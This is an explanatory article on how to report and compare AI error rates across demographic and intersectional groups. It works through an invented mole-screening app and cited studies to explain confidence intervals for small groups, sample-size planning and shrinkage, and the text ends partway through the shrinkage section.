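# Reporting AI error rates by demographic group: small samples, multiple comparisons and claims of a reduced gap

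## Error rates by group and the terms used to compare them

An error rate is the number of mistakes a system makes divided by the number of cases it handles. Most tests of AI systems produce one figure for everybody. Some developers, auditors and public bodies also publish a table that splits the figure by sex, ethnicity, age or skin tone, since a system can do well on average and badly for some of its users. Measuring performance separately for each group of people is called disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example: of 100 people, 90 belong to group A and 10 to group B, and the system is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B. Its overall accuracy is 90%, even though its accuracy for group B is zero.

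In an invented example, a phone app analyzes a photograph of a mole and either flags the mole as possibly cancerous or clears it. The testers photograph one mole per person and learn from a biopsy whether it is cancerous.

| Group | People tested | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned women | 2,000 | 160 | 8.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 1,500 | 135 | 9.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 500 | 50 | 10.0% |
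| Darker-skinned men | 40 | 6 | 15.0% |
| Everyone | 4,040 | 351 | 8.7% |

The overall rate is close to the rates for lighter-skinned people because they make up 3,500 of the 4,040 people. Each of the four groups is an intersectional subgroup, meaning a group defined by two or more attributes at once, here skin tone and sex. Separate tables for women and for darker-skinned people would not show the error rate for darker-skinned women. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, illustrate the problem with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it employed many women in its offices and many Black people in its factories, but the women in the offices were white and the Black people in the factories were men.

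### Each rate has its own denominator

The app can flag a harmless mole or clear a cancerous one. The false positive rate is the share of true negatives (people without cancer) whom the app flags. The false negative rate is the share of true positives (people with cancer) whom it clears. Here, "true positive" means anyone who has the condition, whether or not the system detects it, although many textbooks use the term only for people the system correctly flags.

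| Group | With cancer | Missed | False negative rate | Without cancer | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned women | 200 | 50 | 25.0% | 1,800 | 110 | 6.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 150 | 42 | 28.0% | 1,350 | 93 | 6.9% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20 | 8 | 40.0% | 480 | 42 | 8.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 2 | 1 | 50.0% | 38 | 5 | 13.2% |

The testers examined 500 darker-skinned women, but the false negative rate of 40% is calculated from only the 20 who had cancer. One more missed cancer would raise it to 45%. For darker-skinned men, the rate is calculated from two people, so it could only have been 0%, 50% or 100%. A report that prints "500 tested" beside "40% missed" makes the second figure look much more reliable than it is.

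Intersectional subgroups in real data can be very small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 5,000 diabetes patients and a model that predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. The patients included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80 and six were both Hispanic and over 80. A false negative rate for those six would be calculated only from those who did return to hospital, and would be undefined if none did.

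Which error matters more depends on who bears it. Barocas and colleagues point out that when face recognition controls entry to a workplace, a false positive harms the employer by letting a stranger in, while a false negative harms an employee by shutting them out. A table that reports only one of the rates can therefore miss the harmful disparity.

Some published figures use a third denominator, the cases that the system flagged. Mitchell and colleagues drew up a sample report on a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The program missed a larger share of smiles among men overall than among women. When it reported a smile in a photograph of an older man, it was wrong much more often than for any other group. The first finding is based on actual smiles, and the second on the smiles that the program reported.

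Confusion over denominators is easy to find in the news. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, live facial recognition run by London's Metropolitan Police falsely alerted on ten people between September 2024 and September 2025, eight of them Black. That 80% is Black people's share of the false alerts. Calculating their error rate would also require the number of Black people who walked past the cameras. If they made up 80% of passers-by, their error rate was the same as everyone else's. If they made up half, it was four times as high, and if they made up a fifth, sixteen times. SW Londoner reported the 80% alongside a false-alert rate that had fallen from 87.5% to 0.56% between 2020 and 2025. That rate is presumably the share of all alerts that were false, since a system that wrongly flagged seven of every eight passers-by would have been unusable.

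### Gap, ratio and reference group

The gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, in percentage points. The ratio is one rate divided by the other. The app misses 40% of cancers in darker-skinned women and 25% in lighter-skinned women, a gap of 15 points and a ratio of 1.6.

The difference and the ratio between two groups' error rates can leave very different impressions. Barocas and colleagues imagine a system with a false negative rate of 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people. The difference is only 9 percentage points, but the rate for non-binary people is ten times as high. If the same results are reported as success rates, 99% and 90%, the ratio is only 1.1. One reason to report errors rather than successes is that readers tend to stop noticing differences between numbers in the high nineties, even though doubling the error rate doubles the number of people harmed.

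Every gap is also measured against a reference group. Barocas and colleagues describe comparison with the best-served group, which gives the 15-point gap here. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) instead compares each subgroup with everyone outside it, which makes the gap for darker-skinned women 13.6 points. Compared with all people with cancer, including darker-skinned women, the gap is 12.8 points. All three figures are correct, but readers can't compare gaps from different reports without knowing which reference group each report used.

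### From the people tested to everyone else

The 4,040 people in the test are a sample. A health service that might buy the app needs to know the error rate in the population, meaning all the people who would use it. The rate in the table is an estimate of that rate, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same distinction for tests of language models, treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set.

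The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because only a sample was tested. For a rate *p* among *n* people, it is roughly the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The false negative rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points for lighter-skinned women and 11 points for darker-skinned women. Using 500 instead of 20 for *n* in the darker-skinned group would give 2 points, about a fifth of the correct value.

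One sample can be used to estimate how much repeated samples would vary. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* checks this with blood-sugar readings from 36 people. The formula for the standard error of an average gave 5 mg/dl, and 10,000 simulated repeats of the study gave 5.01. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which they would not be if 500 photographs came from 50 people. Miller found that on two popular language-model tests, whose questions come in related clusters, a standard error that allowed for the clustering could be more than three times as large as one that assumed independence.

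A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For darker-skinned women the interval around 40% runs from about 22% to 61%, and for lighter-skinned women the interval around 25% runs from about 20% to 31% (both by Wilson's method, one of several). Intervals in published work can be wider. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) tested models that read heart scans. The interval for one model's accuracy was 21 points wide for white patients and between 67 and 100 points wide for the other groups, and a 100-point interval includes every possible accuracy.

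The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the true value over many samples, not the probability that one particular interval contains it. Very few people interpret this correctly. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistics. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, and about 2% rejected all six.

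The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data, assuming that the statistical model holds and, usually, that the true rates are equal. To compute it for two groups, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* divides the difference between the rates by its standard error. For the 15-point gap in missed cancers, the result is about 1.45, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.15. If the true rates were equal, samples of this size would show a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in seven. People very often misread the p-value as the probability that the true rates are equal.

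A difference is statistically significant if its p-value falls below a level chosen beforehand, usually 0.05. The American Statistical Association stresses in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that "significant" in this sense does not mean large or important. In the invented app, for example, the two groups of women also differ in their overall error rates, 10% against 8%. The p-value is 0.15 for both this 2-point gap and the larger one, because the smaller gap is based on 2,500 people and the larger one on 220.

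### Where the practice came from

Medical researchers broke results down by group before AI researchers did. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required clinical trials to report results by age, race and gender. The best-known example in AI is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female and found the highest error rates, up to 34.7%, among darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues then proposed model cards, one- to two-page documents that accompany a released model and give its results by group and by intersection of groups, with confidence intervals where possible.

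In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared face recognition systems by race, sex, age and country of birth. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities persist in the institute's current results.

In 2021, Barocas and colleagues set out the choices involved in testing error rates by group, including which groups to compare and which error measure to use. Herlihy and colleagues credit them with the term "disaggregated evaluation", though it already appears among the keywords of the earlier model cards paper. Some statisticians now use the term more broadly. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) uses it for evaluations that can be broken down by type of task, with no groups of people involved.

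### Four ways to over-read a table

The simplest mistake is to treat a noisy rate as a fact. "The app misses half of all cancers in darker-skinned men" matches the table, but the rate comes from one missed cancer out of two. Large datasets can have the same problem because the groups within them can still be small. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) uses more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to find patients about whom two models disagree. One subgroup, defined by age and a cardiac diagnosis, had a high estimate, but the paper does not rank it as a high priority because the estimate was too uncertain.

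Readers also mistake chance findings for real disparities when a report makes many comparisons. The diabetes records of Herlihy and colleagues divide into 32 groups by gender, age and ethnicity. If an auditor compares each group with the rest at the 0.05 level, the auditor should expect one or two "significant" disparities even if the model serves all the groups equally well. If the report then shows only those disparities, their p-values no longer have their usual meaning. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain that every p-value assumes results were not selected in this way.

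Readers can also mistake "not significant" for "equal". The 15-point gap in missed cancers is not significant, so a developer could truthfully announce that there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups of women, and many readers would take that to mean there is no difference. In Australian research that Lytsy and colleagues review, 39% of students read a non-significant result as "no effect" when shown a significance test, compared with 13% when shown a confidence interval.

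The last mistake is to assume that an inequity has ended because the gap has shrunk. Suppose a new version of the app still misses 8 of the 20 cancers in darker-skinned women (40%) but now misses 70 of the 200 in lighter-skinned women (35%), up from 50 (25%) in the old version. The gap has fallen from 15 percentage points to 5, but darker-skinned women are no better off, and the app misses 20 more cancers in lighter-skinned women.

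## Confidence intervals and sample sizes for small groups

An error rate from a small group is of little use without a confidence interval, but the formula most textbooks teach works badly for small groups. That formula gives the Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. If a system makes 3 errors in 30 people, the rate is 10%, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from −0.7% to 20.7%.

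The lower end of the interval is impossible because an error rate can't be below zero. The upper end is too low, and that mistake matters more for people in the group. The interval excludes a true rate of 22%, although a system with that rate would make three or fewer errors on 30 people about 8% of the time. The upper end is too low because the formula computes the standard error at the observed rate of 10%. At a true rate of 22%, the standard error would be 7.6 points instead of 5.5, so a result as low as 10% would be less surprising than the formula implies.

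A larger sample does not reliably make the 95% Wald interval more likely to contain the true error rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it does. When the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it in 94.5% of samples of 591 people but only 79.2% of samples of 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, where the interval extends to 0.5006% with 591 people, which is just enough to include the true rate, but only to 0.4997% with 592.

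Brown and colleagues also checked the warnings that 11 popular textbooks attach to the formula. Under a common one, the formula is acceptable when the expected numbers of errors and correct results are both at least 5 or 10. For a sample of 40 people and a true error rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, but the interval contains the true rate only 91.9% of the time.

### Wilson and exact intervals

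In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson turned the calculation round. His method takes each possible true rate in turn, works out the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For *x* errors in *n* people, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the rates that survive run between

(*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*n*(*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4*n*))) / (*n* + *z*²)

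For 3 errors in 30 people, the middle of the interval is (3 + 1.92)/(30 + 3.84), or 14.5%, and the margin is 11.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 3.5% to 25.6%. It appropriately extends further above the observed 10% than below it, because the true rate has more room to be higher than lower.

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the so-called exact method in 1934. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors, instead of a bell-curve approximation. The lower limit, 2.1%, is the true error rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more errors. The upper limit, 26.5%, is the rate at which there would be the same chance of three or fewer.

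| Errors | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | −0.7% to 20.7% | 3.5% to 25.6% | 2.1% to 26.5% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0% to 11.6% |
| 8 of 20 | 18.5% to 61.5% | 21.9% to 61.3% | 19.1% to 63.9% |
| 1 of 2 | −19.3% to 119.3% | 9.5% to 90.5% | 1.3% to 98.7% |

The last two rows show the missed cancers among darker-skinned women and men in the invented skin app. For the men, the exact interval is so wide that it rules out almost no miss rates.

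For groups of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative that gives 2.9% to 24.3% for 3 errors in 30. For larger groups, they suggest adding roughly two errors and two correct results to the data and then applying the textbook formula. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it is wider than it needs to be and often contains the true rate much more than 95% of the time.

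Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reached a similar conclusion for language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the model's true accuracy. At 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level even on the shortest tests.

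A regulator who needs at least 95% coverage, whatever the true error rate, has good reason to use the exact method even though its intervals are wider. One error in 30 people gives a Wilson interval that starts at 0.6%. If the true rate is 0.5%, Wilson intervals miss it whenever the system makes an error, which happens in 14% of samples of that size. The exact interval for one error starts at 0.08%, so it includes the true rate. For an ordinary table of error rates by group, Wilson is the better default.

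### Zero errors and the rule of three

A developer who finds no errors in a group of 30 may report an error rate of 0%. The Wald interval makes this rate look certain because its standard error is zero when the observed rate is zero. The Wilson and exact intervals both include a true rate of about 11%.

A short calculation gives a similar figure without software. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no errors satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, means that after zero errors in *n* people, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*.

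For 30 people the rule gives 10%, and solving the equation without the approximation gives 9.5%. The table's exact limit of 11.6% is higher because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end. A two-sided version of the rule would use 3.7 in place of 3.

The rule is handy for planning. To support the claim that an error rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 people from the group and no errors among them. To support 0.1%, it takes 3,000. Had the skin app missed none of the 20 cancers in darker-skinned women, its true miss rate could still have been 14%. For the two men with cancer, a perfect result would have been compatible with a miss rate of 78%. (The rule itself breaks down for two people, where it gives 150%.)

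### The interval for a gap

Readers of a table usually want to know about the gap between two groups, so the gap needs its own confidence interval. The textbook method squares the two groups' standard errors, adds them, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96 to get the margin on either side of the gap. This method has the same weakness in small groups as the Wald interval for a single rate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals of this kind contained the true value far less often than their stated coverage when samples were small.

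Robert Newcombe proposed a better method in 1998, which builds the interval for the gap out of the two Wilson intervals. Call the higher rate *p*₁, with Wilson limits *l*₁ and *u*₁, and the lower rate *p*₂, with limits *l*₂ and *u*₂. The interval for the gap runs

from (*p*₁ − *p*₂) − √((*p*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p*₂)²)

to (*p*₁ − *p*₂) + √((*u*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *l*₂)²)

The skin app missed 40% of cancers in darker-skinned women (Wilson interval 21.9% to 61.3%) and 25% in lighter-skinned women (19.5% to 31.4%). The true gap would be smaller than the observed 15 points if the 40% were too high or the 25% too low. The 40% is 18.1 points above its lower limit, and the 25% is 6.4 points below its upper limit. The square root of the sum of the squares of these distances is 19.2, so the interval for the gap starts at 15 − 19.2 = −4.2 points. The same calculation with the opposite limits gives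 an upper end of 37.0 points. The data are therefore compatible with no gap, and also with an app that misses cancers more than twice as often in darker-skinned women.

Two groups' separate confidence intervals can overlap even when their error rates differ significantly, so checking for overlap is no substitute for calculating an interval for the gap. Suppose a system makes 50 errors among 500 women and 75 among 500 men. The Wilson intervals overlap, at 7.7% to 12.9% for women and 12.1% to 18.4% for men. But Newcombe's interval for the 5-point gap runs from 0.9 to 9.1 points, which excludes zero, and the p-value is about 0.02.

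Two groups' 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between their error rates is significant. Checking for overlap by eye adds the two margins of error together, which overstates the uncertainty in the difference, because independent estimates are seldom both far off in opposite directions. If both rates have a standard error of *s*, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92*s*, but the gap is already significant at the 5% level when it reaches 2.77*s*.

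### Repeated trials of the same person

In all of these formulas, *n* must be the number of people, or at least of independent cases. Many tests record several trials per person, and repeated trials of one person can't be treated as independent. Suppose 30 volunteers from one group each try a face-recognition lock ten times, and it fails in 30 of the 300 attempts. With *n* = 300, the Wilson interval around 10% runs from 7.1% to 13.9%, which looks fairly precise. But the failures may all come from three volunteers whom the lock never recognizes. In that case the test has found 3 failures in 30 people, and the correct interval is much wider, from 3.5% to 25.6%.

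Most real tests fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's trials are. It is 0 if knowing that the lock failed once for someone is no help in predicting its next attempt with the same person, and 1 if each person's results are all the same. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten trials each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. Putting 55 into the Wilson formula gives an interval from about 4.5% to 21%.

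Testers can also estimate the extra variation directly from the data. Bowyer and colleagues describe the clustered standard error that Miller recommends for language-model tests. The calculation starts with the ordinary squared standard error, which is 0.0003 for 30 failures in 300 attempts. For every pair of trials from the same person, it multiplies the two trials' differences from the overall average. It then sums these products, counting each pair twice, divides by the squared number of trials and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If three of the 30 people account for all the failures, this adds 0.0027. The standard error rises from 1.7 percentage points to 5.5, the same as for 3 failures in 30 people.

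The bootstrap, a method that reruns the analysis on random samples drawn from the original data, handles clustering with less algebra. The analyst draws 30 people at random from the 30 volunteers, allowing repeats, keeps all ten trials of each person drawn, and calculates the error rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these error rates form the interval. Drawing individual trials instead of people would break up the clusters and give the same narrow interval as ignoring them.

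Bootstrapping by person is still unreliable when the group has few people. In the extreme case of the lock, the bootstrap interval runs from 0%, which is impossible because the lock did fail, to 20% or 23%, depending on the draws. With no failures, every bootstrap sample has a rate of zero, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals and intervals based on the clustered standard error were both too narrow in small samples. On clustered data, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters kept its stated coverage at every sample size. For a group of 30 volunteers, using an effective sample size in the Wilson formula is therefore a safer quick fix than the bootstrap. The bootstrap by person is a sound choice once the group reaches a few hundred.

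In face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, comparisons that share a photograph are not independent. Thirty photographs make 435 pairs, and each photograph appears in 29 of them, so one blurred picture can cause many errors. Error rates in this field are also close to zero, where the Wald interval is least accurate. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) examined several methods under these conditions and found that only Wilson intervals reached their stated coverage.

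### How many people a test needs

A confidence interval is calculated after a test, so before collecting data an auditor also needs to know whether the test could detect a gap large enough to matter. Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size, and auditors usually aim for 80%.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people. When the two groups are the same size, each needs

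(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors an observed gap must reach to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the true gap were exactly that large, half of all tests would miss it by chance. Adding 0.84 standard errors to the true gap raises the share of tests that detect it to 80%.

To detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 683 people per group. For 10% and 12.5%, it gives about 2,500, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. An auditor may also want evidence that the gap exceeds some tolerated level above zero. If the true rates are 10% and 15% and the tolerance is 2 points, the test has to detect the remaining 3 points, which takes about 1,900 people per group. Testing many groups at once increases the required sample further, because corrections for multiple comparisons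 require stronger evidence from each test.

Developers often have plenty of data on the majority and little on other groups. Extra data on the majority helps only up to a point. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test would detect with a stated power. The table shows this difference for a small group of 100 people, with 80% power and an error rate of 10% in the larger group. The calculation assumes the usual significance test, which computes the standard error as if the two rates were equal.

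| People in the larger group | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0 points |
| 500 | 10.5 points |
| 1,000 | 9.9 points |
| 10,000 | 9.3 points |
| Unlimited | 9.2 points |

Once the larger group has more than about 1,000 people, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 in the small group. The formula of Singh and colleagues, which uses each group's own variance throughout, gives a somewhat higher minimum detectable gap, about 11.5 percentage points, however large the other group is. By either formula, a system could fail members of the small group nearly twice as often as everyone else, and a test with a million majority cases would still have a good chance of missing the difference.

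Comparing false negative rates takes even more people, because only those who have the condition count. To detect the skin app's 15-point gap in missed cancers, the formula requires about 150 women with cancer in each group. In the invented data, 4% of the darker-skinned women had cancer, so finding 150 cases would mean testing about 3,700 of them. The testers examined 500. With 20 cancers in one group and 200 in the other, the test had roughly a one in four chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points. The minimum detectable difference was about 30 points, so the test was likely to detect a gap only if the app missed at least 55% or so of cancers in darker-skinned women. Even if the 15-point gap was real, the most likely result was therefore the one the developer truthfully reported, "no statistically significant difference".

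Singh and colleagues show that a fixed number of tests is best divided between two groups in proportion to the standard deviation of the measure in each group, which does not always give an equal split. For a false negative rate, that standard deviation grows as the condition becomes rarer. In the skin example, making darker-skinned women 64% of the sample reduces the total from 5,490 women with an equal split to about 5,090. These answers are approximate because the auditor must guess the rates in advance, from earlier audits or a small pilot study. The tutorial's own example is a model that predicts income from US census survey data. Testing it for a gap in true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as testing for a gap in how often it predicted a high income.

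Repeat trials can reduce the number of people needed. With ten trials per person and a *ρ* of 0.5, about 380 people per group would be enough, instead of the 683 in the first example. With a *ρ* of 1, repeat trials would not reduce the number.

### The smallest group that can show a gap

In some small groups, even the most lopsided result would not be statistically significant. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) showed when this happens by comparing how often a system makes unfavorable decisions about people in each group and about everyone outside it. If the system rejects 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six rejections to show a significant disadvantage, and if it rejects half, the group needs at least nine.

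If a system rejects 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members to show that its own rejection rate is higher, even if every member is rejected. The arithmetic is the same as for the rule of three. At a 90% rejection rate, the chance that all 35 people would be rejected is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. In any smaller group, this could too easily happen by chance. Ferrara and colleagues call the region below such limits the "no-power" zone.

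One proposed test adapts to the size of the group. It uses the textbook formula when the group and everyone outside it each have at least 30 favorable and 30 unfavorable decisions, and a Bayesian interval otherwise. In a trial on records of US criminal defendants, split at random 20 times into training and test data, a fixed rule that flags any gap above 10 points raised an alarm for one small group in about half of the splits. The adaptive test gave the same result every time, "no violation detected". That consistency is welcome, but a test with no statistical power would be just as consistent. Ferrara notes in his thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss disparities in large ones.

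*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) used simulated data to measure how quickly the ability to detect a gap grows with group size. The simulation built in a gap of 15 percentage points, with the classifier correctly identifying 85% of the people it was meant to find in a very large reference group and 70% in a series of small groups. The table gives the share of small groups in which a significance test detected the gap. Group size counts only the people the classifier was meant to find.

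| Group size | Planted gap detected |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 50 | 58% |
| 80 | 85% |
| 120 | 95% |

The figures are noisy because each comes from about 60 simulated groups, but they fit the theory. The formula of Singh and colleagues gives about 73 people as the size needed for 80% power when the other group is very large, and power in the simulation passes 80% between 50 and 80 people. The test was close to useless for groups of five, since it flagged only 9% of those with a real gap, while in a companion experiment it flagged 7% of groups with no gap.

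*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group without a significant result as unresolved, and reporting its raw gap, interval, size and minimum detectable difference. Auditors can then collect more data, combine related groups, or borrow information from them, as shrinkage does. If none of these is possible and there is reason to suspect harm, the paper suggests using other kinds of evidence, such as which features the system uses, how group membership could influence them, and documented practice. This is sensible advice for very small groups, because an auditor can find out that a camera was never calibrated for dark skin even when there are only five people in the group, too few for any statistical method to estimate a reliable error rate.

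### Heart scans and chest X-rays

The heart-scan study *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* shows these limits in a real medical dataset. Its test data came from 599 scans of 577 patients at a Boston hospital. Doctors had graded the scans for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Each of the dataset's three predefined test sets has about 120 scans, with at least 100 of white patients but at most five of Black patients, seven of Asian patients and eight of Latino patients.

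*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* reports balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of three grades of severity. In a test set with four or five scans from a group, some grades have a single scan, and whether the model grades that scan correctly changes the group's balanced accuracy by 33 points. For Black patients, one model scored 33.3% on the first test set, 83.3% on the second and 66.7% on the third. The confidence interval for Black patients ran from 0% to 100%, compared with 33.3% to 100% for Asian and Latino patients and 62.7% to 83.8% for white patients.

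Without the intervals, the averages would seem to rank the four groups, with Latino patients first at 88.7%, well ahead of white patients at 73.6%. But the Latino average comes from test sets of four, eight and three scans. A second model separated sick from healthy Latino patients perfectly on two of these test sets and got every comparison wrong on the third, which had three scans.

The comparison between women and men uses more data but is still inconclusive. The first model averaged 80.5% for women and 69.8% for men, with intervals more than 30 points wide, and the difference was not significant. Women were ahead by 29 points on one test set, and men by 4 on another. The study concludes that the data provide insufficient evidence that the models work for any of these groups, which is more careful than calling the models biased or unbiased.

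Even pooling the test sets would have left too few scans of Black patients for a reliable racial comparison. The whole dataset has 27, and an ordinary accuracy of about 74% measured on all of them would have a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points each way. The study recommends deliberately recruiting underrepresented patients because random sampling adds so few. If a group makes up 1% of a hospital's patients, a random sample needs about 10,000 people to include 100 from that group.

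*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free toolbox for breaking down the performance of medical-imaging models by group, chooses the interval method for each measure. It uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and for the shares of sick and healthy patients that a model classifies correctly. For the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, it normally uses a large-sample formula. It switches to another of Newcombe's methods in groups of 50 or fewer, or when the ranking is perfect, because the usual formula gives very poor coverage in those cases. For other measures it uses the bootstrap. When a measure needs both sick and healthy patients and the group is small, it resamples the two separately so that few bootstrap samples lack one or the other.

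In one of their case studies, Sutariya and Petersen built a chest X-ray test set with one image per patient, which avoids clustering, and aimed for 35 positive cases of each diagnostic label in each of five racial groups. This represents small groups far better than a random sample would, but 35 cases still leave wide intervals. If a model detects 28 of 35, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 64% to 90%.

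The toolbox also lets users set a minimum group size and leaves smaller groups out of the analysis. This keeps meaningless rates out of a report, but it can also hide that a developer hardly tested some groups. In the heart scan data, a minimum of 50 would leave white patients as the only racial group in the table.

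## Estimating groups too small to measure alone

A table that splits results by two genders, six ethnicities and five age bands has 60 cells. With 3,000 test cases, the average cell holds 50, but people are not spread evenly. If 2% of cases come from one ethnicity, 5% come from the oldest age band, and age and ethnicity are unrelated, only about one or two cases will be women of that ethnicity in that age band. Even with 5,000 diabetes patients split into 32 groups, Herlihy and colleagues had eight groups with fewer than ten people and nearly half with fewer than 25.

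Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines six attributes that matter for discrimination in Europe, including ethnic background (nine categories) and nationality (12 categories), which produces 2,592 groups. A test with 3,000 people would have an average of about one person per group.

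### What to do with a small cell

Many reports simply leave small cells out. The reader then can't tell whether the system works for those people, or whether anyone checked.

Some reports merge small groups into a broader one, often called "other". Suppose a system fails 4 of 10 people in one group and 9 of 90 in another. The merged error rate is 13%, which is close to the larger group's 10% but far below the smaller group's 40%. Merging makes sense when the groups probably share a cause of error, such as a camera that handles dark skin badly, but much less sense when they have only their small size in common.

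Reporting a small group's error rate with its confidence interval hides the least. For 4 errors in 10 people, the Wilson interval runs from 17% to 69%, which shows the uncertainty but is not much help to anyone deciding whether to use the system. Sixty such intervals are also hard to read, so software may show only some of them. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox chooses which intersectional groups to chart by adding two ranks, one for the size of the disparity and one for its p-value. A very small group with a large disparity ranks well on disparity but usually poorly on p-value, so it can drop out of the chart.

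When possible, it is best to collect more data, provided that the new cases are a fair sample. Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of unfair sampling using 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analyzed the samples as if they were random. The estimates stayed biased however large the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. An auditor who enlarges a small group's sample by adding people who complained would have the same problem.

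The remaining option is to borrow information from other groups. This gives a usable estimate for every group, but each estimate depends partly on data from people outside that group.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls a noisy small-group estimate towards a value predicted from the other groups, called the target here. The simplest version is a weighted average:

shrunken rate = *w* × the group's own rate + (1 − *w*) × target, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *λ*)

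Here *n* is the number of people in the group, and the target counts as much as data from *λ* people. When *n* equals *λ*, the group's figure is halfway between its own rate and the target. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses the same weight for a different measure, how stable a model's explanations are for people in small intersectional groups.

A principled choice for *λ* is the variance of a single person's result divided by the variance of the true rates across groups. This makes *λ* large when the true rates hardly differ, since an unusual result in a small group is then probably noise, and small when they differ a lot.

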